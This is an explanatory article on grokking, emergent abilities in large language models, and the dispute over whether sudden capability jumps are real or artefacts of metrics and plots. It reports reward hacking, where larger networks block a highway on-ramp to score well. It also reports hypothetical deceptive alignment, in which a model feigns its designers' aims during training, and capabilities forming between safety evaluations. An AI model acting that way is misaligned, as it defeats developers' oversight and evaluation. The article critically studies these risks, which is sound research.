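# Grokking, emergent abilities and the dispute over sudden jumps in AI capability

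## Grokking and emergent abilities as two kinds of sudden improvement

In both grokking and emergent abilities, the measured performance of neural networks on a task stays near chance over a long stretch of a graph and then rises sharply. Some researchers take these patterns as a sign that dangerous capabilities could appear in AI systems without warning. Critics reply that many of the reported jumps come from the choice of score, the size of the test or the way the results are plotted, and that grokking results from gradual change inside the network.

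A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each adjustment is called a step, and the examples used for training are called the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, called the test data, and use them only to check how well the network performs.

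The check matters because a network can succeed on its training data in two ways. It can memorise, storing each answer more or less as a separate fact, or it can generalise, learning a rule that also covers examples outside the training data. In their illustrated introduction to grokking, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) describe a network that does well on the training data but poorly on the test data as overfitted.

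Papers on this subject often report two scores. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the network ranks the right answer highest. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right answer, so lower is better. If there are 97 possible answers, an even guess gives the right one a probability of about 1% and a loss of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). If training raises that probability to 30% while a wrong answer has 40%, the loss falls to 1.2, but the question still counts as wrong, so accuracy does not change.

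### A small network that generalises late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic-like operations, and their best-known run used division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts again at twelve. Modulo 97, it starts again at 97. Dividing 3 by 2 then means finding the number that gives 3 when doubled. The answer is 50, since 2 × 50 = 100, which is 97 + 3. By the same rule, 4 divided by 2 is 2 and 5 divided by 2 is 51, so the answers to neighbouring questions look unrelated until one knows the rule.

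The network received each of the 97 numbers as a separate token, the unit of text that such a model reads or predicts. A human reader knows that 50 is larger than 49, but nothing in the tokens indicated this. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, because division by zero is excluded. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of them and tested it on the rest. The network was a tiny transformer, the design also used in large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

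Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but at that point the network could solve almost none of the equations outside its training half. It showed very little sign of generalisation until about 100,000 steps, and test accuracy came close to perfect only near 1,000,000, roughly a thousand times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training equations. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall.

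Power and colleagues say they set up this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They allowed it a million steps, ten times their usual budget, and switched off weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the network's weights and so favours solutions with small ones. Most of their other experiments used weight decay. Compared with most other changes they tried, it more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise.

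The delay also depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues measured this on a different task, the group S5, in which each equation combines two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects into a third. When the training data made up around 25–30% of all equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, which compounds to a factor of roughly five to eight over five points. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With larger shares of the data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together, so the long plateau occurs when there is only just enough data to generalise. On one of the more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but never generalised within the allowed steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

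Pearce and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they trained over a thousand small models on an even simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones. With too little weight decay, the models only memorised the training data. More weight decay produced grokking, still more made training and test loss fall together, and too much prevented any learning. The run by Power and colleagues shows that grokking does not strictly require weight decay, at least on their task and with long enough training. In both sets of experiments, though, how abruptly the models improved depended on the settings as well as the task.

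### Abilities that appear in larger models

The other half of the dispute concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next token in large collections of text. Developers train them in families whose members differ in scale, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of computation or the quantity of data. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed how such families perform on particular tasks. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such an ability therefore can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper set the terms of the later debate; by 2026 it had over 5,500 citations, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*.

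To apply the definition, Wei and colleagues plotted performance against the computation used in training, with one point for each model. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model answers without further training. They counted an ability as emergent if performance stayed near random up to some scale and then rose well above random.

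Deciding whether performance is "near random" or "well above" it takes judgement. For BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, two of the co-authors classified 210 tasks by hand and labelled a task "emergent" only when they confidently agreed. Their published lists contain 67 emergent tasks, about a third of the total, along with 58 tasks on which performance rose smoothly with scale and 45 tasks on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, some because they had too few questions.

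The table gives five of the plotted cases. The last column shows how many times more computation was used to train the first successful model than the next smaller one in its family. These ratios are calculated from the amounts of training computation that Wei and colleagues list.

| Task | Model family | Next smaller model, near chance | First model clearly above chance | Ratio of training computation |
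|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 2 |
| The same | LaMDA (Google) | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 |
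| Word in Context, judging whether a word keeps its meaning | PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |

On TruthfulQA, the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above random guessing, while the smaller ones did no better than guessing. On MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, the 7-billion-parameter versions of both Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 25%. The comparison includes no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the plot cannot show whether performance jumped at some point in that range or rose steadily across it.

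Arithmetic is the better-documented case. (The plot's label, "Mod. arithmetic", is short for modified arithmetic. McKenzie's caption gives it as "Modular Arithmetic", which could be confused with the task that Power and colleagues used.) The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports a related test of 2,000 random problems for each operation, on which only a completely correct answer earned credit. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80.2%. Memorised answers cannot explain much of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. Wei and colleagues give 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge, although most of the improvement came above that scale. In their sense, an ability emerges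 at the scale where performance begins to rise, which may be well below the scale where the ability becomes useful.

The Word in Context benchmark shows why researchers were surprised. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be at fault. PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times the computation, then succeeded, so GPT-3's failure had been poor evidence of how the next large model would perform.

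Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed scale. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM was smaller and had used less computation. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The effects of scale in their plots therefore partly reflect other things that changed from model to model.

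### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

These results were striking because the same models are predictable in another respect. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had described the contrast a few months before Wei and colleagues' paper. A language model's loss, measured over a broad range of text, follows a power law. Multiplying the computation, data and parameters together by a fixed factor lowers the loss by roughly a fixed proportion. This pattern holds over several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate a model's overall loss before paying to train it, but it cannot predict in the same way what the model will be able to do.

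Ganguli and colleagues used the same GPT-3 arithmetic results, in which models below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They added a family of Google models that write short computer programs. The share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model roughly doubled in size from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This jump is much weaker than the one in arithmetic, and a reader could as easily call it an acceleration.

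A language model's overall performance can improve smoothly with scale even if its performance on individual tasks jumps. Any single task is a tiny slice of everything the model predicts, and Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather on one day, which is harder to forecast than the average for the season. If a thousand tasks each went from complete failure to complete success at a different scale, with those scales spread evenly, their average would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point and look smooth. A thousand gradual improvements would also produce a smooth average, so a smooth overall curve does not show whether individual abilities arrive gradually or abruptly.

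### Training time and scale

Grokking and emergent abilities produce curves of the same shape, but the horizontal axes measure different things. In a plot of grokking, the axis counts training steps, and every point shows the same network, with the same number of parameters and the same data, at a different stage of training. In the plots by Wei and colleagues, every point is a separately trained model, and the axis measures the computation used to train it. Ganguli and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, describing grokking as similar behaviour during the training of an individual model "rather than as a function of model size". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two as separate phenomena.

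This difference makes grokking easier to study closely. Researchers can save a small network at every training step and examine the plateau in as much detail as they like, including the weights. A series of large models provides only a handful of data points, and filling a gap such as the one between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters means paying for another large training run.

The plateaus also differ. In grokking, the network has already fitted its training data, and the delay is between memorising and generalising. By contrast, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that even the largest version of GPT-3 did not overfit its training data by a significant amount. Test loss rose for most of the plateau in the run by Power and colleagues, whereas Wei and colleagues found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in the smaller models while the headline scores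 stayed near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that emergent abilities are an artefact of the metric. Their argument builds on that kind of improvement, so it does not transfer unchanged to a network whose test loss was getting worse.

The two lines of research may yet meet, because researchers can also test a large language model during training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Li and colleagues, who report "the first empirical evidence of grokking in large-scale LLM pretraining", with different subject areas generalising at different times. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) is more sceptical about how widely grokking occurs. It argues that, outside small algorithmic tasks, researchers have produced the effect by starting the network with greatly inflated weights, and that studies without inflated weights report ordinary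 generalisation. Even if Li and colleagues are right, their finding concerns the order of events within one model's training. It does not show whether anyone could have forecast the exam score of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher from its 7-billion-parameter sibling, which would take evidence from models of different sizes.

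## The argument from grokking to unnoticed dangerous capabilities

### Where the warning comes from

In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, included grokking in a broader warning about AI. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) argued that adding more of the same ingredient can change how a system behaves, as when a highway that easily carries 10,000 cars jams with 20,000. Steinhardt listed four such changes in AI. Cheap storage had made it practical to learn from data, and faster hardware had made deep neural networks practical. The two recent cases were few-shot learning and grokking. He took grokking to show that a single model may change qualitatively if its developers simply train it for longer. He concluded more broadly that people who forecast AI by extending existing trends will often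 miss new kinds of behaviour. He conceded that his choice of examples was probably biased.

*ML systems will have weird failure modes*, which Steinhardt published two weeks later, describes a danger called deceptive alignment. A model with aims of its own behaves as its designers wish during training, so that training does not alter those aims, and then pursues them once it is in use. Steinhardt at first found this implausible because it requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and AI systems were then bad at both. He came to discount that reaction because emergence implied that such properties "could easily appear in the future, even without explicit design". He still doubted that events would follow the story closely, in part because a model that really shared its designers' aims would do just as well in training, so the training score gives no reason to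 expect the deceptive one. The essay does not mention grokking. It illustrates sudden change with the first nuclear reactor, in which 56 layers of uranium did nothing and a 57th, left unsupervised, would have killed everyone nearby. The physicist Enrico Fermi knew the threshold beforehand, but Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers had no comparable theory or measuring instrument.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (August 2022), Nanda and Lieberum tied the warning to the inner workings of networks. They speculated that models consist largely of circuits and that each circuit forms in a phase change. Their main example is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the surname Dursley, which the model receives as the tokens D, urs and ley. When D appears again, the circuit finds the earlier D and predicts that urs will follow.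 One part of the circuit records which token came before each position, and another uses that record to find the match. Neither part helps much without the other, so training strengthens both slowly at first. As one improves, the other becomes more useful and training strengthens it faster, so performance accelerates.

In "Phase Changes are Everywhere", a section of their post that they labelled speculation, Nanda and Lieberum suggested that a large model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many small phase changes that occur at different times. They observed the separate phase changes in a small network that learned to add five-digit numbers, where the loss on each of the answer's six digits fell at a different time. With fifteen-digit numbers, they counted sixteen such drops.

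Nanda and Lieberum answered "Probably not" to the question of whether grokking is relevant to large models, because models such as GPT-3 rarely see the same text twice. They thought phase changes might matter more. If most circuits form through phase changes, new capabilities should often appear suddenly, and these might include deception or situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Developers would then get fewer early warnings. Testing for deception throughout training could also fail if a model went rapidly from not attempting it to doing it expertly. Nanda and Lieberum called this reasoning "highly speculative" and added that such capabilities may depend on many circuits and so develop gradually.

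A later post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, took the argument further. Its central section, *What Grokking Feels Like From the Inside*, describes an imaginary AI that learns to predict the night skies of many planets. The AI first memorises each sky, then replaces many of the memorised curves with a little trigonometry, and finally arrives at Kepler's laws, which also work for star systems it has never seen. By the same logic, the post suggests, a network that learns by trial and reward might memorise a complicated strategy and later replace it with a simpler circuit that makes plans of its own, which safety researchers call a mesa-optimiser. If the new circuit were far more capable than the old strategy, it might work out how training had selected it and pretend to have the right aims so that training would keep it. The post reports no experiment in which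 such a circuit forms, and it bases its expectation of a large leap in capability on an analogy with the rise of human culture. One commenter objected that research on grokking provides no mechanism for this, because the training set-ups differ in important ways from those of large language models.

Other writers use the word more loosely. Yang, Yan and Wang refer to the "rapid ability grokking" of frontier models in *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence*, and the phrase seems to mean little more than fast progress. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who signs as Strad summarises Power and colleagues' experiment and calls the rise "very sudden and fast rather than a gradual process". This suggests that the network's internals shifted abruptly, but Nanda and Lieberum had found instead that the internal change began well before the rise and proceeded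 smoothly. Strad draws no conclusion about dangerous capabilities.

### The premises and a missed transition

The worry that runs through these texts can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A flat test score can hide a growing competence.
2. The visible improvement can take less time than the interval between two evaluations.
3. Dangerous capabilities in large models form in this way.

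Therefore, a model that passes an evaluation may acquire a dangerous capability soon afterwards.

A company might, for example, train a model for 100,000 steps, test it for a dangerous skill every 10,000 steps and plan to stop if the score exceeds 20%. If the model scored 2% on every test up to step 60,000 and its score then rose to 90% between steps 61,000 and 64,000, the company would have no warning from the earlier tests. It would discover the rise at step 70,000, 6,000 steps after it ended.

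If the timing of the climb is unrelated to the test schedule, the chance that a test falls within the climb is its length divided by the interval between tests, here 3,000 / 10,000, or 30%. The company would have to test every 3,000 steps to be sure of one reading during the climb, and every 1,000 to be sure of three.

The example also shows the argument's limits. The test at step 70,000 reveals the skill, so the schedule only delays detection. A model also stops learning when its developer stops adjusting the weights, so if the company releases the version from step 60,000, that version will not go through the transition unless someone trains it further. The danger is that the company might release a version from step 65,000 based on the earlier test, or use a partly trained model internally before the next test.

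Small networks do show that a model can develop an ability while its test score stays flat. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible sums. The network developed a general method of adding over thousands of passes through the data, but test loss stayed flat because memorised answers outweighed it. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that "the correct solution was there all along" and that the network had only uncovered it.

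In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely used general systems. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing the answers in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently on new inputs. This argument concerns how to interpret a passing score, and gives no reason to expect a sudden improvement later.

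Whether an improvement falls entirely between two evaluations depends on how long it takes as well as how often the model is tested. In the main experiment by Nanda and colleagues, test loss fell steeply between about the 9,400th and 14,000th of 40,000 passes through the data. Someone who tested every 10,000 passes would have had slightly less than an even chance of testing during the fall. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the improvement took up most of the training, so ten evenly spaced tests would have recorded much of it.

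### When grokking occurs

The argument depends mostly on the claim about large models, and grokking in the strict sense gives that claim little support because it needs unusual conditions. Memorising takes up more of a network's capacity with each training example, whereas a general rule takes up the same amount however many examples it covers. That would explain why the long delay appears only when there is barely enough data to generalise. Nanda and Lieberum found this amount by trial and error for their own tasks. In a later review of the post, Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" and thought it misleading to treat it as a key to how language models learn.

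Something must also push the network away from a solution that already works. This is usually regularisation, meaning training rules, such as weight decay, that favour simpler solutions. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition never grokked without regularisation. They did grok when the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Nanda and Lieberum found that cutting weight decay to a hundredth of its usual strength made grokking take 60 times as long. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in the training algorithm can act as a hidden form of regularisation in runs that grok without weight decay, such as the one by Power and colleagues.

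Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three further tasks to separate the effect of limited data from the phase change itself. In one version of each task, the network trained on new random examples at every step, and in the other, on the same few hundred examples repeatedly.

| Task | New examples at every step | Small fixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Add two five-digit numbers | Loss falls separately for each digit of the answer; no gap between training and test loss | 700 examples: grokking |
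| Continue a sequence that repeats an earlier stretch of random tokens | One sharp fall as induction heads form; no gap | 512 examples: grokking |
| Pick out the only token numbered 10 or higher | One sharp fall; no gap | 512 examples: grokking |

There are about ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a network trained on new sums at every step almost never gets the same one twice, and memorising them would help it little. Its training and test loss fell together. When trained on only 700 sums, the network first fitted those and later improved on others. Its test loss levelled off at about 0.2, far above its training loss, so it had not learned to add perfectly.

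Phase changes can therefore occur without the delay that defines grokking. This matters for the warning because large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they resemble the networks that received new examples. Their abilities might still arrive abruptly. But in modular addition, the flat score hid a working method because memorised answers interfered with it, and that explanation does not apply to a network that has memorised little. A plateau in such a network might hide only partly formed circuits that do not yet do much. This difference is missing from the Alignment Forum post, which classes the formation of induction heads as grokking and includes the claim that more data makes grokking stronger.

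Induction heads are nevertheless the best evidence that phase changes occur in ordinary language models. They form during a short stretch of training, and as they do, the model becomes markedly better at using earlier text to predict later text. Nanda, who worked on the original study at the AI company Anthropic, told AXRP that the team had found them in every transformer it had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, which is less than a tenth of the size of GPT-3. Induction heads are also just one kind of simple circuit with a general use, so it remains an open question whether anything as complicated as deception forms in the same way.

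### Delayed generalisation in language models

Two recent studies have looked for something closer to true grokking during the training of language models. The larger, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), examined OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have released intermediate versions, or checkpoints, from its training. The study used ten checkpoints at equal intervals and counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. It then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had settled. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later, and there was no single moment at which the whole model grokked.

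The sharpness of these rises is hard to judge. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy necessarily reaches its maximum at that checkpoint. With only ten checkpoints, an improvement spread over a tenth of the training run would also look like a single jump.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two different objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li and colleagues trained each checkpoint further to follow instructions before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the original training. They also inferred memorisation from training loss alone, without comparing the model's performance on material it had and had not seen.

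Muckatira and colleagues built such a comparison from a test of English grammar. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", and the model succeeds if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then split the items by whether the phrase being tested, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

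In the 60-million-parameter models, accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the grammatical rule and the training run. Randomly shuffling the items into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce these delays. Overall training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of when the model would master a particular rule.

The delay is real but modest, and it comes from a selected set of cases. Of the benchmark's 67 types of item, Muckatira and colleagues excluded 19 that the model learned too early, 27 on which it never reached 80%, and others that did not suit the method. Of the remaining six, five showed a delay and one showed none in any run. An unfamiliar phrase may also illustrate a rule that the model has met in many other sentences, so the study does not compare memorised answers with wholly new ones. It also measures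 how far one group of items lags behind another, not how steeply either score rises. One group's score could trail the other's by 900 steps and still rise gradually enough for an evaluator to follow.

### From grammar to dangerous capabilities

Neither study tested a capability that would worry a safety evaluator. The closest example in the sources of the warning is a traffic simulation that Steinhardt describes in a talk, *Aligning Massive Models*. A neural network controls some of the cars and is rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learn to time a car's entry onto a highway so that other cars don't have to slow down, and somewhat larger ones do this more smoothly. Beyond a certain size, networks instead learn to block the on-ramp, which keeps the cars already on the highway moving fast. Nanda and colleagues cite related work by Pan and colleagues, in which increasing the number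 of parameters by as little as 30% could produce this kind of reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

In this example, an unwanted behaviour does appear abruptly as an AI system becomes more capable. But the comparison is between separate networks of different sizes, so the example fits emergent abilities rather than grokking. It is a reason for developers to test every new model, even one only slightly larger than the last, but it is little help in deciding how often to test a single model during training.

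How abruptly a complex capability appears also depends on how its parts combine. Suppose it draws on ten circuits that form at different times. If each adds a tenth to the score, an evaluator sees ten small steps and has ample warning. If the task is impossible without all ten, the score stays at zero until the last one forms. In a later review, Nanda leans towards gradual improvement, at least for what he calls "true reasoning", which he thinks is plausibly a mixture of many circuits, each with its own phase change. He adds that the question needs much more evidence from real models.

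## How metrics, small test sets and logarithmic axes can create a jump

The warning about sudden capabilities assumes that a sharp rise on a graph reflects a sharp change in the models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this for emergent abilities. They argued that a family of models can improve smoothly with scale while the score researchers choose makes the improvement look like a jump. Small test sets and gaps between model sizes add to the effect.

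### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the cross-entropy loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of the right token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

Suppose the answer to a test question is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with a probability of about p^L. If researchers instead counted the wrong tokens, they would find about L(1 − p) on average. The table works this out for five-token answers.

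| Loss per token | Probability of the right token (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 3.75 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When p goes from 0.25 to 0.5, the model gets 1.25 more tokens right per answer, but exact match rises by only three percentage points. When p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, the model gets one more token right, and exact match rises by 42 points. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a p of 0.7 gives an exact match of less than 0.1%, and a p of 0.9 gives only 12%.

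Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently, because only the top-ranked option counts. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit for raising the correct option's probability from 30% to 49%, but gets full credit once it reaches 51%. The score on a single question therefore jumps, but the average over a whole test jumps only if the correct option's probability passes 50% on many questions at about the same scale.

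The derivation assumes that token errors are independent and that loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not fully independent. For example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. If errors tend to occur together, exact match is higher than p^L (it equals p in the extreme case where the tokens are always all right or all wrong), so the formula makes the curve too sharp. The assumption about loss matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with the power laws for overall loss, but these do not establish how loss on a single task behaves, so researchers have to check the assumption task by task.

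### Accuracies too small to detect

Exact match also makes weak models hard to tell apart. With 100 questions, the score can only move in steps of one percentage point. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1%, as in the first row of the table, would get every question wrong about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The graph would then show zero both for this model and for one with a hundredth of its accuracy. Researchers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

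Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on the GPT-3 family, using the four sizes then available to the public: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, performance appeared to jump as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. The models improved smoothly with size on this score.

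They also kept exact match as the metric and generated more test questions, which made lower accuracies measurable. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

The outputs were the same under both scores, so the change of metric alone must have removed the apparent jump. It is less certain how smooth the underlying improvement is, because the curve has only four points and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. The four models did not include the 13-billion-parameter version, where Wei and colleagues had placed the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction.

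### Evidence from other models

Schaeffer and colleagues could not obtain the outputs of most other model families, so they worked from published scores. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, they found that over 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, 35 had no labelled cases. This concentration fits their explanation, but the two metrics are natural choices for any test with a definite right answer. The 92% figure would therefore be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use them.

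They added that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 metrics and 10 model families gives about 88,000 combinations (they put it at around a million). Anyone who searches that many curves for sudden rises is likely to find a few by chance.

BIG-Bench included outputs from Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model assigns to each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a small shift in probability changes the score only a little.

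Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected to this test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model does twice as well, but neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores better than uniform guessing as progress. By their reading of the LaMDA plots, only the largest model achieved this, so the emergent pattern remained. This reading depends on their guess that the plotted scores had been divided by the number of options.

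Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image-recognition networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One method was to give a network credit only when it classified every image in a group correctly.

### What logarithmic axes show and hide

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A logarithmic score axis has a different effect from a logarithmic axis for scale or training time.

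A logarithmic vertical axis makes differences between small accuracies visible. On an ordinary axis, 0.1% and 3% both lie close to the bottom of the graph. On a logarithmic axis, the distance between them is larger than the distance from 3% to 59%, so an apparent plateau becomes a steep climb. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted their higher-resolution arithmetic results this way. The test must be large enough to measure a score above zero, because zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

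Jason Wei, lead author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, answered several criticisms in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Because an accuracy of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, he suggested plotting the error rate instead, and reported that the curve kept the same shape. But this check misses changes at the low accuracies in question. When accuracy rises from 0.1% to 3%, the error rate falls only from 99.9% to 97%, which looks flat on either kind of axis.

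A logarithmic horizontal axis can make a steady rise look sudden. If a score grew in proportion to computation, from 1% to 10% to 100% over two tenfold increases, the graph would be a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it would stay near the bottom and then rise steeply.

Wei replied that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic between about 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on an ordinary axis. The published scores for three-digit addition support this. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point per billion parameters between roughly 6 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion from there to 175 billion. An ordinary axis therefore flattens the later rise but keeps the bend at its start. Wei also defended the logarithmic axis as the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiples. The three PaLM models, for instance, have 8, 62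 and 540 billion parameters.

In plots of grokking, the logarithmic axis compresses the late part of training. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, test accuracy rises between about 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. On the logarithmic axis, this stretch is as wide as the one from 100 to 1,000 steps, but on an ordinary axis it would fill nine tenths of the graph. The rise therefore took at most about 900,000 steps, though accuracy could have climbed steadily throughout or made most of its gain in a much shorter interval.

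In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a transition without using a logarithmic axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and tracked the length, variety and correctness of its words. On an ordinary axis of training steps, these statistics shifted abruptly as random fragments gave way to real words, but the loss curves showed no such change. This is evidence that a sharp transition can appear without a logarithmic axis. It is weaker evidence against the argument that metrics can create jumps, because a word is correct only if all of its characters are, much like an answer scored by exact match.

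### When only a complete answer counts

Wei's main reply was that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 has little practical value. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the dispute to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are accurate, but the result of the race depends on whether the athlete clears the hurdle.

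This matters for safety because some harms also require every step to succeed. If a model completes each step of a 50-step cyberattack with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. The danger to the target can therefore rise sharply even if the model improves smoothly at each step. An evaluator who had measured the reliability of each step could find that smooth improvement useful, but as Windows on Theory points out, people often do not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. Real attacks may also allow retries, which would make success possible at lower reliability.

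A smooth score would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict the score that matters, but Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He and his colleagues had found an early improvement in loss among small models, but they had not been able to use it to forecast when accuracy would rise.

Prediction has improved somewhat since then. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of experiments with 25 collections of training text. Continuous scores from models trained with 0.01% of the target computation made results on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and three other benchmarks over 80% predictable. But the purpose was to choose between training datasets, not to forecast the scale at which a flat score will start to rise.

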